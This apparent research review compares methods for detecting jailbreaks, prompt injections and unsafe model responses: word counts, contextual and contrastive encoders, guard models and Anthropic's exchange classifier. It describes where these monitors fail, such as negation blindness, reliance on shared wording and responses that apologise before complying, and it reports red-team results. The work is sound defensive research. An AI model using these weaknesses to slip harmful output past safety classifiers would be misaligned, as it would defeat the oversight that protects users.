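On familiar data, scores rise from TF-IDF to the frozen encoder and again to the fine-tuned encoders. But the test set has only 40 harmless prompts, so a 5% false-alarm rate is two false alarms. The results on unfamiliar harmful requests are better evidence that context helps. There, the scores of both encoder methods fell less than those of word counts, probably because a request in new words can still have a vector close to those of similar requests in training.

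The order reversed on the harmless prompts with suspicious words. Plain TF-IDF had the highest ROC-AUC, and adding the flags lowered it from 0.923 to 0.778 because the flags match this kind of wording. The frozen encoder did worst, at 0.647, although context should resolve such cases. Akinrele and Gowda attribute the success of TF-IDF to regularities in the dataset rather than to robustness. The attacks and the harmless prompts come from separate collections, so differences in style could have helped TF-IDF.

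DeBERTa's 60% recall on that test is an average over three splits, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points, compared with 10 points for TF-IDF. Fine-tuning DeBERTa once on a training set of this size could therefore produce an excellent detector or a poor one.

Akinrele and Gowda also tested LLM Guard, a ready-made scanner that uses a DeBERTa model fine-tuned to find injections. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 33% of attacks on the standard benchmark, more than any other detector in the table, but only 0.3% when the harmless prompts contained suspicious words. Fine-tuning did not stop this contextual encoder from reacting to single words.

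The order of the methods also depends on the threshold. Akinrele and Gowda chose thresholds on familiar data and kept them for the other tests. On the standard benchmark, RoBERTa had a much higher ROC-AUC than TF-IDF but a lower macro-F1 (0.643 against 0.673), which is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. RoBERTa ranked prompts well, but its threshold was poorly set. TF-IDF had the same problem on familiar data, where its accuracy was 60%, below the 73% that a detector would have reached by always answering "adversarial". Comparing only F1 or accuracy would mix up the quality of the features with the choice of threshold.

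The study also can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. BGE-small is smaller than RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and Akinrele and Gowda fine-tuned only the two larger models, so part of the gap may come from size. It is also unclear whether the ranking would hold for responses, which need not contain any of the commands found in injection prompts.

### The missing comparison on responses

No published study appears to compare word counts, contrastive embeddings and a fine-tuned contextual encoder on the same responses without their prompts. *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* compared BERT with simpler classifiers on response text, but its labels were refusal and compliance. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) trained a filter on response embeddings. It varied the encoder and tested whether adding the question, or emotion and sentiment scores, improved the filter,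 so it cannot show what an encoder adds to word counts.

The nearest substitute is Kadadekar's (2026) *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*. Kadadekar trained the same logistic regression on frozen embeddings of responses and on 12 surface features, which cover length, wording, punctuation, capital letters, lists and refusals. The embeddings came from two sentence-embedding models and two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, whose token vectors Kadadekar averaged. The labels are "safe" and "unsafe", so a positive is any harmful response, whether or not an attack produced it.

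Two of the three datasets have human labels, and for these Kadadekar used only prompts or pairs with both safe and unsafe responses. A detector cannot then succeed by recognising the topic. As a check, classifiers that received only the prompt fell to near chance on this matched data. For the other dataset, Aegis 2.0, a jury of language models supplied the labels, and Kadadekar did not match the prompts. The scores are ROC-AUC, with the range over the four encoders:

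| Dataset | Test responses | Length alone | 12 surface features | Frozen embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 1,868 | 0.529 | 0.561 | 0.632–0.695 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 3,486 | 0.595 | 0.640 | 0.733–0.843 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 948 | 0.554 | 0.615 | 0.818–0.857 |

Every encoder beat the surface features on every dataset, so the embeddings contain information about safety beyond length and style. The advantage on BeaverTails was only 0.07 to 0.13, and even the best encoder there ranked about three in ten safe-unsafe pairs in the wrong order. The larger advantage on Aegis could be partly due to topic.

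Twelve surface features are a much weaker baseline than TF-IDF with thousands of terms. Much of what the embeddings add may come from words and phrases such as "detonate" or "upgrade today", which a TF-IDF detector would also have captured. Kadadekar also fine-tuned no encoder and truncated responses at 256, 384 or 512 tokens, depending on the model. The results support using embeddings over crude style measures, but do not show whether context helps a detector that already uses word counts.

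### Whether encoders escape word overlap

Encoders are supposed to represent meaning rather than wording. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested this with groups of three texts: an anchor, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares many of the anchor's words but means something else. For the anchor "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes," the paraphrase has individuals "positioned close to" the table, and the distractor repeats the anchor but with closed boxes.

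With a for the anchor, p for the paraphrase, x for the distractor and D for the distance between two vectors, a model succeeds on a triplet if:

D(a, p) < min{D(a, x), D(p, x)}

The success rate is the share of triplets that meet this condition. If the distances were in random order, a third of triplets would meet it, since each of the three distances would be equally likely to be the smallest. Rizwan and colleagues applied the test at every layer of two embedding models built from language models, and of pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3.

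The embedding models were nearly perfect on CounterFact, a dataset in which the distractor concerns a different person or place. They did much worse on SugarCrepe++, a set of 4,752 triplets of image captions, when the distractor changed only an attribute, such as "open" to "closed", or a relation, such as who does what to whom. Swapping the refund and the voucher is a change of that kind. In the general language models, success was lowest around the middle layers and rose again in later ones, but failures on the captions remained common even near the final layer. Instruction tuning mainly improved the later layers. Averaging the token vectors usually worked better than taking the last one, most clearly on CounterFact.

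Metrics based on encoders showed the same bias. BERTScore, which compares texts using contextual token vectors, is meant to reward a summary for its meaning. Rizwan and colleagues had a language model write, for each of 500 documents, a text that reused the document's words but was about something else. BERTScore scored this text at least as high as the real summary for 64% of the documents. BARTScore, which uses the probability a model assigns to the text, did so for 20%.

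Smaller sentence encoders have the same problem as the large language models that Rizwan and colleagues studied. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, had GPT-4o rewrite 875 statements of opinion twice, once with the same stance in different words and once with the opposite stance in nearly the same words. An encoder was correct if the statement's vector was more similar to that of the rewrite with the same stance. Guessing would give 50%. BGE-large scored 6.3%, all-mpnet-base 8.2%, e5-large 26.7% and sentence-T5-XL 48.3%. On ordinary statements from online debates, the same encoders scored between 58% and 65%, because people who agree often use similar words.

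The reason lies partly in how the test measures similarity. Cosine similarity, the usual measure, gives every direction in the vector space equal weight. Blair and colleagues split the difference in similarity between the two rewrites into a part due to stance and a part due to wording and style:

similarity(a, p) − similarity(a, n) = stance part + wording part

Here a is the original statement, p the rewrite that agrees with it and n the rewrite that opposes it. When the wording part is negative and outweighs the stance part, a is more similar to n than to p. In one example, a statement that something should be legal had a similarity of 0.87 to a near-copy that said "illegal" and 0.82 to a paraphrase that agreed with it. Blair and colleagues learned a projection of the same frozen vectors from people's votes, which changed the similarities to −0.74 and 0.99. The frozen vectors already contained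 the stance, but cosine similarity gave too much weight to the shared wording.

This weakens the objection for detectors with a trained head, which can weight the directions that matter more heavily than the rest. A detector that measures only the distance to known attacks has no such correction. But a trained head learns to discount wording only if its training data includes cases where wording is a poor guide to the label, such as a manipulative reply and an honest one in almost the same words. Even then, the correction may be partial. In *Focus On Facts*, fine-tuning raised the share of correct choices from 0.42% to 29.37% over 8,327 triplets, so most choices still favoured the near-copy.

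An encoder can therefore beat TF-IDF without interpreting negation or quotation. It may simply recognise synonyms, so that training on "discount" helps it classify a text containing "bargain". This is useful, but much closer to word counting than its advocates suggest. Benchmark scores can hide the difference. When *PTEB* (2025) paraphrased the texts in 20 embedding benchmarks, average scores fell on 18 of them, which suggests that the models had relied partly on shared tokens. Surface cues can also mislead safety classifiers that judge responses. In *GLiGuard* (2026), adding a classifier for categories of harm raised the F1 on responses in the HarmBench benchmark from 88.9 to 91.0. On XSTest, whose harmless prompts deliberately resemble harmful ones, it lowered the F1 from 75.0 to 74.3, partly because the added classifier sometimes reacted to such cues.

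## The view that detectors should learn distances between responses

A classifier head learns one boundary from its training data. If airline assistants start inventing deadlines to hurry customers, a developer has to collect and label examples, then retrain the classifier to catch them. Advocates of contrastive representations would instead train the encoder to place similar responses close together. The developer can then check for invented deadlines by comparing new responses with the stored vectors of a few known cases.

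A reviewer can also check an alarm by reading the stored case nearest to the flagged response, which is much easier than interpreting 768 weights. And the detector can flag a response that is far from every stored case. A classifier head may give such a response a probability near 0 or 1, because it uses only the side of the boundary the response's vector is on and its distance from that boundary.

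Most contrastive encoders are also contextual. The sentence encoder all-mpnet-base-v2, for example, computes its vectors through attention, as BERT does. Contrastive training compares responses with one another, whereas ordinary fine-tuning compares each response's predicted label with the judge's label. A developer can combine the two objectives.

### The loss for one anchor

Each training step takes a response (the anchor), another that counts as alike (the positive) and several that do not (the negatives). *S-SimCSE* (2021) gives a common form of the loss, which in the notation used here is:

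loss = −ln [ exp(s(a, p) / τ) / ( exp(s(a, p) / τ) + Σ exp(s(a, n) / τ) ) ]

Here s is cosine similarity, the sum runs over the negatives n, and τ is a constant called the temperature. The loss is small when the anchor a is much more similar to the positive p than to any negative.

Suppose the anchor is "Money is tight for you, so take the voucher today" and the positive is another manipulative reply, with a similarity to the anchor of 0.8. One negative is honest advice, "Money is tight for you, so the larger refund makes sense", with a similarity of 0.6. The other is "Refunds arrive within five days", with a similarity of 0.1. At a temperature of 0.1, the exponentials are e⁸, e⁶ and e¹, or 2,981, 403 and 2.7. The positive's share is 0.88, so the loss is about 0.13. If the honest advice's similarity rises to 0.8, the positive's share falls to 0.50 and the loss rises to about 0.69.

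Training pushes the anchor away from each negative in proportion to that negative's exponential. In the first case, the honest advice counts about 150 times as much as the sentence about refund times. At a temperature of 1, it would count only 1.6 times as much. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on negatives that closely resemble the anchor, which a detector most needs to separate from it. It also makes labelling errors more harmful. If the judge mistakes a manipulative reply for an honest one, training pushes that reply away from other manipulative replies, most strongly from those most similar to it.

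### Where the pairs come from

Contrastive training doesn't always need labels. In *SimCSE*, Gao, Yao and Chen (2021) put each sentence through the encoder twice with dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network. The two slightly different vectors form the positive pair, and the other sentences in the batch are the negatives. Pretrained encoders tend to place their vectors in a narrow part of the space, and Gao and colleagues show that this training spreads them more evenly.

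Sentence-BERT, by contrast, learns from labelled pairs of sentences, so *DiffCSE* (2022) lists it among the supervised methods. SimCSE also has a supervised version, in which the positive is a sentence that follows from the anchor and the negatives include one that contradicts the anchor. These labels raised the average rank correlation on standard tests of sentence similarity from 76.3% to 81.6%.

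Supervised contrastive learning uses class labels instead, so any two texts with the same label form a positive pair. From 100 adversarial and 100 ordinary responses, a developer gets 9,900 positive pairs and 10,000 negative ones. This suits small datasets, but the pairs still contain only 200 different texts. An oddity shared by most of the adversarial texts will recur in thousands of pairs.

### What counts as alike

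A developer could group responses by topic, by harm or by attack, and each choice trains the encoder to ignore something else.

An encoder that groups responses by topic places the two replies that begin "Money is tight for you" close together, since both advise a customer on vouchers and refunds. It then fails to distinguish manipulation from honest advice. SimCSE without labels probably tends to group by topic. Most other sentences in a batch are about something else, so the encoder can usually tell them apart by subject, and nothing in the training rewards it for separating good advice from bad.

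Grouping by harm puts the voucher reply next to "You have nobody to ask, so trust me and upgrade" and moves the honest advice away. The encoder learns to ignore the product on sale and the opening clause, which is what an auditor of sales assistants would want. But it also learns to ignore how the harm came about, so an answer to a plainly worded dangerous question ends up among jailbroken answers. Harm categories can also overlap. In *NYUAD at ArGuard Shared Tasks* (2026), which classifies unsafe prompts in Arabic, the model often assigned bullying and self-harm to the broader category "harm to others". A single "harmful" label avoids this problem, but it trains the encoder to give sales pressure and bomb instructions similar vectors, although they have little else in common.

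Grouping responses by attack puts everything a role-play jailbreak produced together, including the refusals. This could help an investigator trace a campaign, but the encoder would learn to ignore whether the attack succeeded. Ergün and Onan's labels would have this effect because they depend only on whether someone had modified the prompt.

### From distances to a decision

The simplest decision rule looks up a response's nearest neighbours. *NYUAD at ArGuard Shared Tasks* stores only known unsafe prompts and flags a new prompt if its average cosine distance to the five nearest is below 0.45. Accuracy was 84.7%. This evidence is indirect because the system classifies prompts rather than responses, and its vectors came from a general OpenAI embedding model with no contrastive training for the task. A detector of this kind also misses any attack unlike those it has stored. To catch unfamiliar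 attacks, it would have to store ordinary responses and flag any new one far from all of them, but it would then also flag harmless answers on unfamiliar subjects.

A second rule averages the vectors of each class and compares a new response with the averages. Suppose a response has a similarity of 0.7 to the adversarial centre and 0.5 to the ordinary one. Its cosine distances, which are one minus the similarities, are 0.3 and 0.5. A softmax turns them into a score:

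p = exp(−0.3 / T) / ( exp(−0.3 / T) + exp(−0.5 / T) )

With T set to 0.1, p is 0.88. The developer can update a centre without retraining the encoder. But because a centre is an average, it can fall between two very different groups of attacks and represent neither. Using several centres per class reduces this problem.

A linear layer is the logistic regression already familiar from the other detectors. It is closely related to the use of class centres. If all vectors, including the two centres h and b, have length one, the difference between the two similarities is:

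z · h − z · b = z · (h − b)

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the numbers in the response's vector z, where the weights are the difference between the centres. A trained linear layer can have any weights, so it can give a large weight to a small but reliable difference that the averages barely reflect. However, it needs its own training step and may fit chance patterns in the data.

### Class centres against a linear layer

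In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, Qiu and Li (2026) compared the two rules on the same encoder. They fine-tuned all-mpnet-base-v2 on about 16,000 pairs per dataset, treating two harmful or two benign texts as alike and a mixed pair as unlike. They then built 4 to 12 centres for each class and compared every test item with the nearest centre in each class.

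The evidence is indirect because none of the inputs is a response alone. WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak supplied prompts, TomGibbs supplied multi-turn attacks rewritten as single prompts, and BeaverTails supplied questions with their answers.

| Dataset | Test items | Accuracy, linear layer | Accuracy, class centres | ROC-AUC, linear layer | ROC-AUC, class centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 8,154 | 94.4% | 94.1% | 0.987 | 0.986 |
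| WildJailbreak | 12,006 | 95.5% | 95.2% | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| BeaverTails | 8,154 | 82.2% | 80.5% | 0.894 | 0.877 |
| TomGibbs | 896 | 95.3% | 89.7% | 0.958 | 0.964 |

Contrastive fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the class centres by 9.1 to 18.0 percentage points and that of the linear layer by 3.8 to 12.6 points. After fine-tuning, the centres nearly matched the linear layer on two of the prompt datasets. On BeaverTails, the only dataset whose labels concern answers, the centres missed 23% of the unsafe pairs, while the linear layer missed 19%.

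Even the BeaverTails scores are weak evidence of how well detectors work on responses read alone. In Kadadekar's matched test on the answers alone, frozen embeddings reached at most 0.695. Qiu and Li reported higher scores from a different test with a fine-tuned encoder, but some of the difference probably reflects which questions tend to get unsafe answers.

Qiu and Li also note that the centres needed 15,846 labelled examples on BeaverTails, while the linear layer used 51,846. The difference comes from their experimental design, which gave the linear layer a separate set of 36,000 examples. That layer has 769 values to learn and might have done as well on the data that produced the centres.

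Their additional experiment shows that the results depend on which texts the encoder is trained to treat as alike. After the first round of training, they sorted the harmful texts into clusters and trained the encoder further to separate those clusters too. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which approaches 1 when items are much closer to their own group than to the next. On WildGuardMix, the score for the harmful clusters rose from 0.22 to 0.89 over five rounds, while the score for harmful against benign texts fell from 0.91 to 0.47. The ROC-AUC of the class centres fell from 0.986 to 0.961 on WildGuardMix and from 0.877 to 0.833 on BeaverTails, while that of the linear layer fell by only about 0.01 on each dataset. Training an encoder to separate types of attack may therefore make a detector slightly worse, particularly if it relies on raw distances.

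### Contrastive training on human and machine text

Isolating the effect of the loss requires training the same encoder on the same data with and without it. In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for a detector that separates human from machine writing, so the result is again indirect. They added a supervised contrastive loss to the usual classification loss, treating a text and its paraphrase as a positive pair and texts of the opposite class as negatives.

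Adding the contrastive loss raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) on one test set and lowered it on another. On summaries, translations and paraphrases, it rose from 84.0% to between 85.0% and 85.5%, depending on the weight of the loss. On MAGE, a collection with text from 27 generators, it fell from 93.2% to between 90.1% and 92.6%. When Mady and colleagues repeated the training without the contrastive loss, balanced accuracy on a third dataset had a standard deviation of 0.75 points, so gains of about one point could be due to chance.

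Their explanation is that grouping texts by meaning makes the encoder less sensitive to the subtle stylistic traces that distinguish machine writing. This may not be a problem for adversarial responses, where style is often a distraction and meaning matters more. The choice of training pairs still matters, though, because an encoder trained to ignore a difference can't use it for detection.

Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?*, report a more favourable result on the same task. Their contrastive detector reached 96.0% accuracy on RAID, the dataset they trained it on, compared with 95.3% for a fine-tuned BERT. On academic abstracts from another dataset, it reached 97.8%, compared with 76.8% for BERT. Sandhan and colleagues attribute this success to the scientific abstracts in RAID, which are similar in style. But on M4, which includes informal text from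 Reddit, the contrastive detector's accuracy was 50.8%, compared with 66.4% for BERT, and it recognised only 4% of the machine-written texts.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the contrastive loss, because the contrastive module used DeBERTa, a newer encoder than BERT. The paper, which was not peer reviewed, also reports a precision of 100% and a false-positive rate of 7% for the detector on RAID. These figures can't both be right, because perfect precision means there were no false positives.

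### Refusals that look like compliance

Critics object that the bias towards shared wording that Blair and colleagues measured can make a refusal look like compliance. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example of two long sentences that say funding may be available and differ only in the words "very well". Their cosine similarity is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) calls this weakness negation blindness.

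A rule based on unadjusted distances may therefore treat "I can't explain how to pick the lock" as one more case of the attack.

Contrastive training can correct the problem if the pairs include such cases. In the worked example, the negative whose similarity rose to 0.8 was like a refusal that repeats the request, and the loss pushed it away strongly. The labelled version of SimCSE uses contradictions as negatives for this purpose. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) fine-tunes an encoder to be more sensitive to negation and hedging, using sets of three sentences generated by a language model. It reports that variety in these examples matters more than their number.

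Another remedy is to replace cosine similarity with a score trained on negation. The BLEURT metric uses a pretrained encoder to score generated text against a reference. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) introduced NegBLEURT, a negation-aware version of BLEURT, and a rule-based tool for negating sentences. NegBLEURT usually scores similar texts well above zero and contradictory ones below it.

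### NegBLEURT Forest

In *NegBLEURT Forest*, Sleem, Francois and colleagues (2025) used this score to look for jailbreaks. They began with the consistency of repeated answers. If a jailbreak depends on exact wording, small changes to the prompt should sometimes make it fail, so the answers should vary between compliance and refusal.

They labelled 161 harmful prompts by hand, inserted, replaced or reordered between 1% and 25% of the text, and generated ten responses to each altered prompt. For each response, they averaged its similarity to the other nine, and they took the highest of the ten averages as the measure of consistency:

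consistency = max over i of [ (1/9) Σ S(Rᵢ, Rⱼ) ], with the sum over all j other than i

Successful and failed attacks overlapped heavily when S was cosine similarity. NegBLEURT separated them better, but the overlap returned when the changes reached about 20% of the prompt.

The formula can cause the measure to miss successful jailbreaks. Suppose two refusals or two compliant answers have a similarity of 1, and a mixed pair has 0. Five refusals and five compliant answers give a consistency of 4/9, or 0.44, which would stand out. Nine refusals and one compliant answer give 8/9, or 0.89. Ten compliant answers give 1, the same as ten refusals, so a jailbreak that works every time gets the same score as one that never works.

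The detector that Sleem and colleagues built from this finding instead compares a single response with about 50 stock refusals. A language model first picks the sentence that reads most like a refusal or apology, or the opening sentence if none does, and the software trims it to 15 to 20 words. The detector then combines the sentence's embedding, its NegBLEURT score against each stock refusal, and its cosine similarity to their centre.

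An isolation forest makes the decision. It repeatedly splits the data at random points on random features and counts the splits needed to isolate each item. Unusual items need fewer splits. Sleem and colleagues set the forest to expect exactly one outlier among the stock refusals and the new response together, and count the attack as successful if the new response is that outlier. The expected share of outliers is in effect a threshold, set by a rule instead of by tuning, although they describe the method as free of predefined thresholds.

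On responses to the original prompts, NegBLEURT Forest caught every successful jailbreak. For Llama 2 7B, its F1 was 0.899, while the best of four alternatives reached 0.292. For Gemma 2 9B, its F1 was 0.890, below the 0.985 of a method based on SmoothLLM, which alters a prompt several times and takes a majority vote over the responses. Judging by its precision and accuracy, NegBLEURT Forest also flagged about one in five failed attacks on Llama and one in six on Gemma. The expected rate would have been about 2% if the models' real refusals had resembled the stock phrases.

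The comparisons on altered prompts are much less reliable. For Gemma's responses to reordered prompts, the precision, recall and accuracy reported for the alternatives imply 36 successful attacks among 161 responses, but the figures reported for NegBLEURT Forest imply 84. The methods can't have been scored against the same labels, so NegBLEURT Forest's advantage (an F1 of 0.881, against 0.571 for the best alternative) may not be real.

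When Sleem and colleagues removed components one at a time, the NegBLEURT score was the only one that helped with both Llama and Gemma. Without it, F1 over the original and altered prompts fell from 0.869 to 0.762 for Llama and from 0.868 to 0.767 for Gemma. Removing the embedding lowered F1 to 0.830 for Llama but raised it to 0.899 for Gemma. Selecting one sentence helped only with Llama. This step is also weak against responses that apologise before giving dangerous instructions, because it is likely to keep the apology and discard the rest.

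Measuring consistency still requires the prompt, because someone must alter it and sample again. The same applies to the simplified version that Luo and Gowda tested on several outputs. A forum moderator or an auditor without the system prompt can't do this. They could run the final detector on a single response, but Sleem and colleagues tested it only on answers to harmful requests, where a refusal is the right response. Like a harmful answer, "The museum opens at nine" doesn't resemble a refusal, so the detector would probably flag it unless someone already knew the question was harmless.

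## The view that the response alone is not enough

Detectors based on word counts, contextual encoders or contrastive encoders score only the text of the response. If a model writes the same sentence after an attack and after an ordinary question, each detector must score both copies the same. Sceptics conclude that no choice of features can make up for the missing prompt.

### The limit for an ideal detector

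Suppose a model answers 100,000 prompts, 5% of which are adversarial. It writes "The second option suits you better" after 3% of the adversarial prompts and 1% of the ordinary ones. The sentence then appears 150 times after an attack (3% of 5,000) and 950 times after an ordinary prompt (1% of 95,000). The chance that any one copy came from an attack is:

P(attack | response) = 150 / (150 + 950) ≈ 0.14

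The sentence is three times as common after attacks, so seeing it raises the probability of an attack from 5% to about 14%. No classifier that sees only the response can improve on this, because all 1,100 copies of the sentence are identical. It can flag them all and raise 950 false alarms, or flag none and miss 150 attacks. The sentence would have to be 19 times as common after attacks for the probability to reach 50%.

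The same reasoning applies to long responses, even though models seldom repeat them word for word. Each one suggests an attack only to the extent that attacks are more likely than ordinary prompts to produce it.

Now suppose the detector also receives the prompts. Of the 1,100 prompts that produced the sentence, 200 contain an odd instruction, and 140 of those are attacks. A detector that flags these 200 makes 70 errors (60 false alarms and 10 missed attacks), whereas the best rule without the prompts makes 150. If the prompts contained nothing useful, the detector could ignore them and still make only 150 errors. An ideal detector given both texts therefore can't do worse than one given only the response.

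Information theory expresses this as two inequalities, with Y for the label, P for the prompt, R for the response and f(R) for any features computed from the response:

I(Y; f(R)) ≤ I(Y; R) ≤ I(Y; P, R)

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Computing features can lose information about the label but can't create it. Adding the prompt can't remove any of that information. But real detectors learn from limited data, so an extra input can make them worse.

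### Which targets suffer most

The missing prompt matters most when the label records whether an attack took place. A response such as "Meets the requirements, invite to interview" may result from a hidden instruction in a CV or from a strong application. Ergün and Onan's labels were of this type, which helps explain why their classifiers did much better with prompts than with responses.

The prompt matters least when the response is harmful in any setting. Working instructions for a bomb are dangerous whether they answer a jailbreak, a plain question or a request for a short story, so an ideal detector could label them without the prompt.

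Many responses fall in between. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of "Sure, here is the recipe", which may be harmless or harmful depending on what the user asked for. Manipulation also varies in how much it depends on context. "You have nobody to ask, so trust me and upgrade" puts pressure on the reader whatever came before it, but the airline assistant's voucher advice is bad only because the customer could have had a larger refund.

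### Combining prompt and response

In *PROOD*, Tint (2025) uses both texts to detect prompts that a system should treat as out of bounds, such as harmful requests or questions it lacks the tools to answer. For each category, Llama 3 writes 200 prompts that belong to it and 200 that don't, and answers them all. An encoder converts each prompt and each response into a vector, and PROOD joins the two vectors into one, z. It then fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the joined vectors of each group and scores a new pair by comparing its likelihood under the two:

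score(z) = ln [ p₊(z) / p₋(z) ]

Here p₊ is the distribution for the category and p₋ the one for everything else. To limit the number of values to learn, PROOD assumes that each number in the prompt's vector is correlated only with the corresponding number in the response's vector. Without this restriction, the method overfitted the few training examples and its F1 was zero on all three benchmarks, even though it had both the prompt and the response, as the restricted version did.

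The closest competitor was COOD, which Tint adapted to score prompts by their distance from known examples. Tint also tested that scoring rule inside PROOD, apparently on the joined vectors. The table gives F1, averaged over categories for OR-Bench:

| Benchmark | What the detector must find | COOD, prompt only | COOD's rule, both texts | PROOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustLLM | Questions that need unavailable tools | 0.943 | 0.958 | 0.987 |
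| OR-Bench | Toxic prompts among harmless ones that look toxic | 0.891 | 0.912 | 0.927 |
| AdvBench | Harmful requests with junk text added | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.934 |

If that reading of the middle column is right, most of the gain on AdvBench comes from adding the response, and most of the gain on TrustLLM comes from the new scoring rule. Tint suggests the response helps on AdvBench because the junk text obscures the prompt but not the model's answer. PROOD's lead is small on OR-Bench, where GPT-4 reached 0.911 by judging the prompts directly.

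The AdvBench figures for COOD are inconsistent, though. Tint reports that COOD caught 95% of the harmful prompts at a false-alarm rate of 7.8%, which implies a ROC-AUC of at least 0.876, but gives the ROC-AUC as 0.821. The size of the gain on this benchmark is therefore uncertain.

PROOD's labels also describe the prompt, so the response is only evidence of what the user asked. Tint did not test the response alone. The results show that adding the response can improve a detector that already has the prompt, whereas the sceptics claim that adding the prompt improves a detector that already has the response.

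In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) used labels that describe the response. Seven open-weight models with 2 to 27 billion parameters answered about 6,000 prompts, including ordinary questions, harmful requests and injections. A language model then labelled each of the 41,944 responses by whether it complied with a malicious intent. On a sample of 1,050 responses, its labels matched one human annotator's in 95% of cases and the other's in 93%.

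Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned five classifiers on prompts with their responses, then tested them with and without the response. Only 3.6% of the test responses were harmful, so the chance level for PR-AUC is 0.036:

| Classifier | PR-AUC, prompt only | PR-AUC, prompt and response |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.459 | 0.646 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 0.885 |
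| WildGuard | 0.379 | 0.685 |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 |

Llama Guard went from near chance without the response to the best score with it. The comparison probably exaggerates the value of the response, since the classifiers were trained on both texts and then tested on the prompt alone. Mishra and colleagues did not train any classifiers on prompts alone, and this study has no response-only test.

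### Current guard models

Guard models are classifiers, often language models themselves, trained to moderate prompts and responses. Most recent ones judge a response together with its prompt. *Exstill* (2026) ran several guards this way on the same held-out items and reported F1 scores for unsafe responses of 69.8 to 86.5 on BeaverTails and 66.4 to 79.9 on WildGuardTest. The guards did better at classifying the prompts in WildGuardTest, with F1 between 71.1 and 89.2. Judging a response can therefore be harder than judging a prompt, even when the guard has both texts.

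*RealGuard* (2026) reports average F1 scores over five response benchmarks, weighted by benchmark size. Roblox Guard 1.0 scored 81.4 and WildGuard 77.9, while Llama Guard 4 scored only 64.4, although it has 12 billion parameters.

HaloGuard 2.0 is much smaller, with 0.8 billion parameters. It updates its estimate after every token of the response, so the system can stop a harmful answer partway. Its macro F1 on six English benchmarks was 83.6, 2.6 points above the best competing token-by-token guard. These are the developers' own figures, and they used parts of the benchmarks to choose the rule for raising an alarm. On the held-out parts, the score was 83.3.

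Comparing such scores with those of response-only detectors would not show how much the prompt contributes, because the test items and labels differ. For example, *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) presents responses to guards without their prompts and reports an F1 for unsafe responses of 0.756 in one test setup and 0.671 in another. That difference is three times HaloGuard's lead over its nearest competitor.

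### Anthropic's exchange classifier

The best-known test of classifying the prompt and response together comes from Anthropic. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate prompt and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which evaluates both texts while the model is still generating its response.

Cunningham and colleagues then paid people to break each system. The testers looked for a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions.

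| | Separate classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.0089 |
| Share of real traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.038% |
| Relative computing cost | 100% | 150% |

The rate of successful attacks fell by about half, and so did refusals on real traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, attributes the improvement to better recognition of disguised outputs.

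Two vulnerabilities are too few for a precise estimate. At the old rate, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four, and the chance of finding two or fewer would have been about 21%. The old output classifier was also a smaller model than the exchange classifier, and the two systems protected different versions of Claude. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the difference in Claude versions matters little, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

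The old system also used the prompt, through its separate prompt classifier, so the experiment compares classifying the prompt and response separately with classifying them together. A detector with only the response would presumably have done worse than either system, but the experiment doesn't measure by how much.

Computing power is a smaller obstacle than one would expect from the 50% increase. A later version screens all traffic with probes on the model's activations, which need little computation, and sends only about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. This version needs 3.5% of the computing power of the old safeguard, and testers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts.

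### When the prompt misleads the detector

Real detectors can rely too heavily on the prompt. Lenin and colleagues trained a guard in the conventional way and tested it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. It classified both responses correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right, and a guard that ignored the responses would get none, because it would give both the same verdict.

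The training data encouraged this shortcut. Of 144,721 unsafe responses, all but 3,122 were harmful from the first token, so the guard could usually predict the label before reading much of the response. Lenin and colleagues trained it further on 106,043 responses aimed at its mistakes. About half of the unsafe ones turned harmful only partway through. They then averaged the weights of the old and new models. Macro F1 rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false alarms fell by 38%.

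Other guards may have a similar bias. *AnchorRep* (2026) describes preliminary experiments in which Llama Guard judged responses without the harmful prompt to avoid this bias. In the same project, WildGuard received both the prompt and the response because its training had included adversarial prompts with their responses.

A response-only detector can't make this mistake, though it can learn other shortcuts. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that guard models tend to treat refusal phrases as a sign of safety, so they might pass a response that apologises and then complies.

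Only the response shows what the model did. In Mishra and colleagues' data, at least 93% of the responses to prompts labelled malicious were safe. Prompt and response labels agreed for only 50.46% of the pairs, partly because many of the prompt labels marked injections rather than requests for harmful content. Models also differed in which prompts they failed on. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful response from at least one model, only 18 drew one from all seven.

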